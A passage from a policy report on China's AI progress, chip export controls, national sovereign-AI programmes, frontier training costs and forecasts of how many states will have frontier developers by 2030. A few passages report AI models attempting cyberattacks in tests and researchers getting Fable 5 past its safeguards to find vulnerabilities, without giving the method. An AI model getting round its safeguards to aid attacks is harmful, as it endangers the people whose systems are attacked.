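Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack. Its overall cyber score is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

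These results don't necessarily contradict the high rankings. Building a website is a common task with many good examples to learn from, whereas few people can write a complete browser exploit. Kimi K3 seems close to the leaders on ordinary work but much further behind on the hardest tasks.

The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than the measured one. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

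### Where the progress came from

Foreign chips have probably contributed the most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of the country's AI computing power and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from court cases and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, then allows for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

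Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low estimate is about as large as the amount smuggled.

Domestic chips have mattered much less for training. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found only two notable Chinese models trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which makes its chips harder to use.

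This may be changing. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run finished models, which is easier than training them.

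Efficient methods helped Chinese developers do more with the chips they had. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which saves a lot of computation. But DeepSeek published its methods, so they narrow the gap with its American competitors only until those competitors adopt them.

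Distillation is the hardest contribution to measure. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in violation of its terms. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. If the three companies split the exchanges equally, each would have received 8 to 21 times that amount, which is a lot of training data but less than the "orders of magnitude" more that CNAS claims.

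A company can also use a stronger model to remove errors from training data or grade the answers of the model it is training. CNAS argues that capable companies wouldn't spend so much effort on distillation if it didn't work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much they gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS also notes that Chinese models are closer to American ones on coding than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that, but so could a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

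Distillation might also help explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. A company can only copy what the stronger model outputs, and public American models are supposed to refuse requests for serious attacks.

### Did the controls slow China or build its chip industry?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls are working because SMIC can't get past its current manufacturing process and Huawei can't make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. It calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, it would have about 5% of Nvidia's computing power that year and 4% in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei did make 800,000, so the public estimates were too low, but the Council was right about Huawei's share because Nvidia was growing too. Much of Huawei's output also depended on foreign parts, including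 about $500 million worth of wafers it had obtained from TSMC through an intermediary.

Anthropic, which competes with the companies that the controls hold back, also credits the controls with preserving the American lead in computing power, but it concedes that Chinese models are "not far behind".

Hugging Face argues the opposite, that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls got stricter and that scarcity probably led to many of the efficient methods Chinese developers have published. Chinese chipmakers certainly gained customers. Before 2022, few Chinese AI companies had reason to struggle with Huawei's software because they could buy from Nvidia. Now the problems they report can help Huawei improve it.

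The export controls are only partly responsible for China's chip industry. The state chip fund and the first Ascend chips predate the 2022 controls, and Beijing has kept out American chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. China is protecting its chipmakers much as Japan and Brazil protected their computer makers.

Both readings are probably right. The controls have left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and have given Huawei a better chance of eventually supplying them. The delay to Chinese developers matters most over the next few years. If Huawei catches up after 2030, the controls will have helped create a supplier that Washington can't cut off. Domestic chips would also be harder for foreign inspectors to count.

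Although China's models are nearly as good as the leaders' models, they rely on foreign chips, so for now they are in the fourth outcome on the five-outcome scale, like the C919. If Chinese developers had to train only on domestic chips, they would move to the second outcome, independent but behind, and would probably fall further behind than they are today.

### What other states share with China

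China began this drive with a huge domestic market, many engineers, plenty of capital and an existing chip industry. Other states have some of these advantages. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, the component that China lacks most, but its home market is small. Taiwan has the best chip factories and an even smaller market. The European Union has 450 million people, many engineers and ASML, but no manufacturer of leading AI chips, and its members would have to agree on who runs a common project. India has the population and the engineers but no advanced chip factories, and the Gulf states have capital and energy but few engineers of their own.

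China's advantages also reinforce one another. Zhipu, for example, has drawn on both engineers and capital. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it was worth $7 billion when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, according to CAISI. The market has been less of an advantage so far, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

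Most other states can buy Nvidia's chips legally, an advantage over China that lets them start faster. But they still depend on Washington, which in June 2026 also restricted foreign access to two American models. A chipmaker in one of these countries would also have to compete with Nvidia at home, as CII did with IBM in France.

So far no other state has come close to China's results. China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that about two-thirds of the government-backed models that other countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion.

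## National AI programmes since 2023

Governments in 67 countries have backed their own AI projects since 2023, but very few of those projects aim to train a frontier model. In June 2026 a US order took two of the world's best models offline, which gave other governments a stronger reason to train their own. Seven European states have since launched a joint laboratory with a little over €1 billion, while one detailed estimate puts the cost of reaching the frontier at $500 billion.

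### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for finding and fixing security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

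On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

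Mayer Brown, an American law firm, considers the order unprecedented. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. If remote use now counts as an export, the same power could apply to many other American cloud services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to strike the order down.

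On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to that model for a group of American organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter against Amazon's technique.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, the order denied American allies a capability they could have got from China.

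*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes those allies' loss of access under the order as collateral damage from American domestic policy. When Washington earlier withheld computers from France and engines from China's COMAC, it was pressuring a particular country, which could bargain or retaliate. In June 2026 the allies had nothing to concede, because the dispute was between Washington and an American company.

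### What allied governments said and did

Three days later, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met at Evian in France. President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that shared access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides (The National, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted countries access to advanced American models (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

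The EU had already negotiated such an arrangement in early June, giving its cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order blocked that access soon afterwards. An agreement with a developer evidently offers little security unless the developer's government supports it.

Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects some of their responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of building competitive AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing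 power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Macron promoted a joint effort with India.

Their governments' actions were more modest. The Commission published its main response to dependence on foreign technology on 3 June, before the order. The package was meant to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, but Nolan writes that the Commission had not confirmed who would pay. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart made a similar change, but neither involves training a frontier model. In July the Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that included more structured access to advanced models, so it was still trying to secure its supply of foreign models while it talked about replacing them.

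### What the 184 projects are

CNAS's index of government-backed sovereign AI projects contained one project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 started in the previous six months. Nearly all the projects in the index therefore predate the June order.

Infrastructure projects, such as data centres and schemes that give local researchers cheap computing time, made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. A government can buy a data centre, and it is useful whichever model runs in it. Training a frontier model requires a data centre, but also skills that don't come with the building.

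About 40% of the projects to build a model train it from scratch, and their number has roughly doubled every year. Most of the others whose origins are public adapt a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of these foreign models are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Chinese models, almost absent before 2025, are now the basis for projects in six countries. Projects in five of these countries (Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates) use Alibaba's Qwen.

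CNAS finds that all the models trained from scratch, most of them under 70 billion parameters, lag far behind the frontier. They can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better than one of Meta's models. The quality needed to translate official documents is nearly fixed, so a canton with a good enough translation model doesn't need a new one every six months.

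The effort is narrower than the total of 67 countries suggests. Four in ten back only one project each, and ten countries account for nearly 40% of all projects. India has the most, with 11. CNAS names only India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan as examples of places with working programmes in all three of computing, models and data.

### The strongest candidates

Outside the United States and China, seven countries or groups of countries have the best claim to be building towards the frontier. Most of the figures below for countries outside Europe date from 2024 to early 2026, and governments don't always spend what they announce. The lags are rough inferences from rankings and release dates.

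| Candidate | Main models | Computing power | Money | Lag | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and the EU | Mistral Large 4 | Public supercomputer JUPITER, about 24,000 Nvidia chips; Mistral's own clusters | €3 billion for Mistral; over €1 billion for a joint laboratory | Probably over 8 months | Nvidia chips; some foreign investors |
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1 (519 billion parameters), LG's K-EXAONE (236 billion) | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in 2025 | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | Probably over 8 months | Nvidia chips |
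| Gulf states | Falcon and K2 (United Arab Emirates), ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | One-gigawatt cluster planned in Abu Dhabi | Tens of billions of dollars, much of it invested in American companies | Probably over a year | American chips and export licences |
| Japan | SoftBank's Sarashina (460 billion), Preferred Networks' PLaMo | Public supercomputer ABCI 3.0, about 6,000 Nvidia chips; private clusters | About 1 trillion yen over five years, planned | Probably over a year | Nvidia chips |
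| India | Sarvam (105 billion), Param2 (17 billion) | About 38,000 subsidised chips | About $1.2 billion over five years | Probably over a year | Imported chips |
| Britain | None near the frontier under British ownership | Public supercomputer Isambard-AI, about 5,400 Nvidia chips | £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | No comparable model | Nvidia chips; Google DeepMind's parent is American |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A (111 billion) | Large public AI supercomputer still planned | C$2 billion for computing, from 2024 | Probably over a year | Nvidia chips |

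Every one of them depends on American chips. They differ more in how they are organised and in how much they are spending.

Mistral is the strongest company on the list. In October it presented its new model as the best open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026). That claim may well be true, but the model still trails several Chinese models, so it is probably more than eight months behind the American leaders. Mistral trained the previous version, Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. With 675 billion parameters, Large 3 was already much larger than nearly all the government-backed models.

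Mistral's independence has limits too. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announces that the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung led the round, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). A minority investor can't switch Mistral off the way Washington switched off Fable 5, but the deal shows that Europe's national champion needed money from outside Europe to raise a sum that is small by the standards of the leading American developers.

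Europe's public AI programmes are large but thinly funded. In July, the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres with a planned cost of €30 billion. Only about €1 billion of that was committed, and the chips would still be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries launched an industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion in September. Neither programme is a plan to create a frontier AI developer.

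South Korea has organised its effort as a contest. In 2025 the government chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate them in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. This rule makes more sense as a way to force the teams to learn every step of training than as a way to secure supply, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight component once a company has downloaded it. Brazil's similar insistence on local computer parts raised prices and held manufacturers back, but it applied to hardware, which foreign suppliers can stop selling. The competition resembles Japan's computer industry, which did better with several rival companies than the ministry had expected from one.

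The Gulf states can pay for almost anything but need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. Gulf funds have also bought stakes in American developers, which might give them better access to AI than a mediocre model of their own would.

### Europe's joint laboratory

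Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a research laboratory that pools public computing power and private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

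EFAI is a fully joint project, since several states support one developer. But it is far too small to train frontier models by the usual methods. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, puts EFAI's computing power at 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

Suppose the chips are Nvidia H100s, each doing about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and that the laboratory gets 40% of that in practice:

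100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

If EFAI spent its whole allowance for a year on one model, that model would get a little over a quarter of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model, and EFAI would have nothing left for experiments. Newer chips would increase the training compute several times over, but the American developers are buying them too.

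According to Le Fil IA, the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. Leicht calls this approach a long shot, though he doesn't dismiss it, and thinks a developer with far more computing power would be more likely to find the new method first. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which also bet on a new approach, is a discouraging precedent.

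Europe also has little time, if European officials are right. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) attributes that deadline to an EU envoy speaking in late November. EFAI would use up four to seven of those months before opening. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that, a day after the launch, eight large European companies also promised to work together on AI projects, and Macron said Europe could win the race.

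### What it costs to reach the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski, citing research from 2024, report that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, if governments approve a project today and it takes two years to start training, it will face costs 4 to 12 times as high as on the day of approval. After four years the factor is between 16 and 150. That range is too wide to base a five-year budget on, and growth may slow when money or electricity runs short. But in all these cases, a fixed annual budget covers a smaller share of the cost of frontier training each year.

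Leicht, a specialist in AI policy, has tried to price the whole attempt. He assumes a coalition of governments that wants its own frontier developer within about four years. He stresses that the figures are informed guesses:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
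| Computing power from rented and existing machines, before the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. More than half would pay for about three million advanced Nvidia chips and the buildings to house them, which would need five to six gigawatts of power. Leicht chose that number because it is roughly what one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would have few customers to serve at first, so it could use more of its chips for research.

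The payments to voters and industries are the most unusual item. They include cheaper electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centres, and compensation for people harmed by AI. Leicht calls them "effectively a package of bribes". An unpopular four-year project must survive several elections, so the payments matter even though a purely technical estimate would leave them out.

Staff cost so much because the project would have to hire researchers away from American developers and compensate them for the shares they would give up by leaving. It would employ about 3,000 people and pay ordinary technical staff an average of over $3 million a year. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers earning $5–8 million a year, but their pay over four years would come to between $3 billion and $4.8 billion. Correcting this barely changes the total.

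The $500 billion estimate may be too low, since American developers will probably add more chips than they have scheduled so far. It may also be too high for a government that would accept being a few months behind, because Chinese developers have come that close with far less computing power. By Leicht's account, Anthropic alone pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster, and EFAI's initial funding would cover about one month of that rent.

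Rich countries could raise $500 billion. Spread over four years, it would take about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia each year. Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025.

### The case for a joint project

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford report from November 2025, proposed a joint effort before the American order made the idea urgent. Under the proposal, middle powers that can't compete alone would pool their money, chips and researchers to avoid depending on either the United States or China. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told Fortune that he did not want two dominant countries each to control part of the world.

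Leicht also argues that a coalition could resist American pressure better than one country could. He expects Washington to use trade and defence, as well as chips, as leverage against a project that looked likely to succeed. His coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because all three depend heavily on American protection.

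He would run the project as a single company. Its founders would have real authority, existing firms such as Mistral would supply people but not management, and a senior official in each country would handle relations with its government. This addresses the problem that ruined ELDO, the European rocket organisation, where nobody was in charge of the whole rocket. To discourage withdrawal, each member would commit most of its money in advance and lose it by leaving, a bargain comparable to one that helped Ariane survive.

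Chips are the harder problem because the project would need three million of them from an American company, and the US government could refuse to license them. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold what the American chip industry needs from it, above all ASML's machines. China used rare earths as leverage to regain its supply of aircraft engines, which suggests that such threats can work. But ASML also needs American parts and customers, and the Netherlands would have to risk its most valuable company for a project it shares with many others.

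Leicht thinks that anything less ambitious is "sovereignty theatre". Governments can buy access to the best models unless Washington cuts it off, and if it does, a developer that stays a few months behind won't help, because it will no longer be able to study or distil those models. The leading developers also use their own AI agents for a growing share of their research, so a follower with weaker agents could fall further behind.

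This leaves out the case that has happened, a cut-off of less than three weeks. During those weeks, a hospital or bank that could switch to an eight-month-old model was much better off than one with no alternative. A respectable follower is useful insurance against short interruptions, and probably helps in negotiations over price and access too. It wouldn't be enough if frontier models gave their owners a decisive military advantage, which is the situation Leicht has in mind.

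Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether frontier AI is worth the money. She told Fortune that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, especially if the leading models are only a few percentage points better. The gap may be about that small on ordinary work, but it was much wider on the hardest tasks, such as the browser attacks in the tests of Kimi K3. The strength of her argument therefore depends on what a government wants the model to do.

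Leicht doesn't expect governments to attempt his plan. He recommends that they bargain for access to American models and get better at using them. He gives the $500 billion figure partly to show what a serious attempt would require.

### Is Airbus a good model?

Supporters of a joint project often call for an "Airbus for AI". Leicht adopts only the ownership part of the comparison. Governments would carry the early risk, as they did with launch aid for Airbus, and would own shares that might become very valuable. That part seems reasonable. Airbus is also good evidence that European governments can cooperate on an expensive technology for decades.

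The comparison with Airbus fits much less well on timing. Airbus could take decades to catch up with Boeing, partly because its aircraft stayed competitive for years. Leicht estimates that a new frontier model would be useful for about three months before it needed a successor. A joint AI project would therefore have to raise money for the next model before it had earned much from the last one. CII had the same problem with computers.

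Airbus also gave each member its own part of the aircraft to build, so each country could see the jobs it was paying for. Countries could divide an AI project's data centres in much the same way, and Leicht expects them to. The research would be harder to divide, because a few hundred people working closely together make most of the important decisions. If every member insisted on its own laboratory, the project would start to resemble ELDO.

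Winning customers is the one thing a new AI developer might find easier than Airbus did. An airline that changes supplier must retrain pilots and mechanics, whereas many companies can switch AI models in days. Easy switching would help the project win customers quickly if its model was good, just as interchangeable memory chips helped Japan, but the project would lose them as quickly if its next model was late. Leicht therefore expects governments would have to steer their own companies towards the project's models at first, a policy he admits is "a recipe for disaster" if those models are poor.

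## How many states will have a frontier developer

At the end of 2030, most likely only two states, the United States and China, will have a frontier developer. About nine states will be able to train a model as good as the best models of late 2026. Both figures are this report's own estimates, based on how often past self-sufficiency drives succeeded and adjusted for how AI differs.

### The cases side by side

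The table counts each state once per technology and each joint project as one attempt. It leaves out the countries that developed a technology first, since they had nobody to catch up with. It classifies unfinished drives by where they stand now. The one exception is Ariane, which counts as a success because it matched the leaders for two decades.

| Technology | Trigger | Tried | Matched the leaders or crossed the threshold | Independent but behind | Years taken |
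|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (moving) | IBM's dominance, refused sales | 5 | 1 (Japan) | 1 (Soviet bloc) | 16 (Japan) |
| Jet airliners (moving) | American dominance, prestige | 13 | 1 (Airbus) | 1 (Soviet Union) | 34 (Airbus) |
| Fighter engines (moving) | Reliance on foreign engines | 2 | 0 | 1 (China) | Nearly 40 so far (India) |
| AI chips (moving) | American export controls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 so far (China) |
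| Commercial launchers (moving) | American conditions on launches | 2 | 1 (Ariane) | 0 | About 15 (Ariane) |
| Satellite navigation (moving) | American control of GPS | 5 | 2 (EU, China) | 1 (Russia) | 14 (Galileo's first services) |
| Reaching orbit (fixed) | Missiles, prestige, doubts about foreign launches | 13 | 12 | – | 8 (Germany's Isar) |
| Nuclear weapons (fixed) | Military threats | 16 | 9 | – | About 7 before 1970, 17 since |

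Five of the 28 attempts at a moving frontier matched the leaders, or 18%. At fixed thresholds 21 of 29 succeeded, or 72%.

The gap in success rates comes more from how success is defined than from the technology. France, Britain, the Soviet bloc, Japan and Brazil all built working computers, but only Japan kept up with IBM. If the goal had been only a working computer, all five would count as successes.

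The speed of the frontier only partly explains which drives succeed. Airliners improve much more slowly than computers did, yet only one attempt in 13 succeeded. Galileo cost about as much as developing a new airliner and did well, but taxpayers paid for it and it didn't have to make a profit.

### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state can adopt a military innovation only if it can pay for it and its organisations can change enough to use it. His theory fits much of this record.

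Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a lot of organisational change, because the navy has to learn to run the ship together with its aircraft and escorts. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are expensive too, but they require less organisational change. A state can also pay for a bomb gradually, and even a crude one matters when it is finished.

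A frontier developer is more like a carrier fleet. It needs a great deal of money and an effective research organisation, and slow investment achieves little because a model that arrives two years late is no longer a frontier model. Among today's candidates, only China has plenty of both money and researchers. Mistral has the researchers but not enough money, and the wealthy Gulf states have few researchers of their own.

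Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He thought commercial demand might spread AI quickly, as it had spread railways, and that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. But if training needed more computing power than companies in most countries could afford, he expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Frontier models have turned out to be that expensive. (He was writing about how armies would use narrow, single-purpose AI, so he wasn't forecasting the number of frontier developers.)

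### A first estimate

Laplace's rule turns the record at moving frontiers into a base rate:

(5 + 1) / (28 + 2) = 20%

Computers alone give 2 in 7, or 29%, and airliners alone give 2 in 15, or 13%.

The eight candidates besides the United States are China, Europe, South Korea, the Gulf states, Japan, India, Britain and Canada. Europe counts once, whether it succeeds through Mistral or through its joint laboratory. On a stricter view, only the first four have enough money or computing power to be serious candidates. By contrast, *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani 2026) rates South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as partially sovereign and puts the EU and Britain a step lower. But it grades whole supply chains, including energy and minerals, so a country can score well without training good models.

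Multiplying the candidates by the base rate gives the expected number of successes:

| Candidates | At 13% | At 20% | At 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Including the United States, the expected total is between 1.5 and 3.3 states, or 2.6 if each of the eight candidates has a 20% chance of success. This calculation treats China as an average candidate, which it plainly isn't, and assumes that the other seven are really trying to reach the frontier.

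### China in 2030

This forecast counts a state as having a frontier developer if one of its developers has released a model about as capable as the best released anywhere, meaning no more than about eight months behind it. China roughly meets that standard now.

China has perhaps a 70% chance of still meeting the standard for having a frontier developer in 2030. Its lag has stayed at seven or eight months despite export controls, and it has several strong developers, so one company's failure wouldn't matter much. The main danger is a shortage of computing power, because its domestic chips will probably still be years behind Nvidia's.

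If the standard were three months, about as long as any recent model has led, China's chance would be more like 30%. The State of AI Report notes that Chinese models have reached the top five on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but that none has taken and held first place.

### The other seven

At the 20% base rate, the expected number of successes among the other seven candidates is 1.4. The multipliers below adjust that figure for several features of AI. They are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

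| Adjustment | Multiplier | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven candidates at 20% | | 1.40 |
| Few are aiming for the frontier | ⅓ | 0.47 |
| 2030 is only four years away | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Rising costs | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Scarce chips | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Open weights | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Distillation | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| Private capital | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The largest reduction in the count is for intention, because none of the seven states has committed anything close to the $500 billion that a serious attempt might cost. Counting all seven as attempts would repeat the mistake of the nuclear forecasters, who assumed that states able to build weapons intended to build them. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that over 60 countries have a national AI strategy but only a handful have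 backed it with dedicated money for sovereign computing. Perhaps a third of the seven will make a real attempt in time to matter, most likely after another American cut-off.

Time is also short. The successful drives to reach a moving technological frontier took 14 to 34 years. AI companies can move much faster. For example, xAI trained Grok 4 within about two years of its founding, but it could buy as many American chips as it could afford and hire from its American rivals.

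Rising costs justify only a small reduction in the estimate, because the base rate already includes cases where leaders such as IBM outspent their followers. However, the cost of AI training is growing unusually fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single frontier model will cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and they put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion.

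High chip prices or a refusal to supply chips can hold a developer back. As Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 10% rise in its price raises the total cost by θ × 10%. The metal gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, and the risk is losing the supply altogether. For AI chips, both price and supply are risks. They account for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, so a 10% price rise adds 5 to 7% to that cost. Supply is also concentrated, since one company sells about 86% of AI chips and another does about 90% of the advanced packaging they need.

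AI that helps with AI research probably favours the leaders, who can use their best agents before anyone else sees them. IBM's engineers used IBM computers too, but no technology in the table fed back into its own development so directly. History is therefore little help in judging the size of this effect, which could be much larger than the table would suggest.

Open-weight models reduce a country's need to build its own. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel said that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity and that countries can adapt open models to local needs, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. A government that takes this advice won't become a frontier developer. But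 researchers can also learn how good models work by studying open ones, so the reduction is small.

Distillation works in the candidates' favour, though leading developers are trying to block it.

Private capital does the most to help more states get a frontier developer. Horowitz observes that technologies with commercial uses generally spread much faster than purely military ones, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy them. Mistral got closer to the frontier than any government laboratory outside the United States and China, and investors could fund another company like it without waiting for a parliament to approve the money.

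The result is 0.2 expected successes, which means about a one-in-six chance that at least one of the seven gets there. Treating that chance as independent of China's 70% gives this estimate for the end of 2030:

| States with a frontier developer | Probability |
|---|---|
| One | 25% |
| Two | 63% |
| Three or more | 12% |

If a third state does make it, Europe is the most likely, followed by South Korea and the Gulf states.

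Two states can still have many developers between them. Akimitsu finds that production of large AI models is about as spread out as it would be among 20 organisations of equal size.

### Matching the best of late 2026

The answer is very different if we use a fixed threshold and count the states that will be able, by the end of 2030, to train a model as good as the best of late 2026. A state counts as able if a developer under domestic control has trained such a model, or could do so within a year on chips the developer already has.

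The task will get much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose that the best model of late 2026 took 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A developer that starts training three years later has had 36 months of progress:

5 × 10^27 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 2.2 × 10^26

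That is about 1.5 times what Europe's small joint laboratory could do in a year with Nvidia H100s, and far less than South Korea could do with the chips it has been promised.

The eight-month halving time may be too short. It comes from research published in 2024, and leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, so followers may not benefit from all the progress. If the halving time were 16 months, the model would need about 10^27 operations, or about 86,000 H100s running for a year. Several of the candidates could still manage that.

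The base rate for drives toward a fixed threshold is (21 + 1) / (29 + 2), or 71%. Counting only drives to build the bomb gives 56%, and counting only drives to reach orbit gives 87%. At 71%, the expected number of successes among the seven candidates is 5.0, and the other two rates give a range of 3.9 to 6.1. The United States already has a frontier developer and China almost certainly will, so adding them to the five gives a first estimate of seven states.

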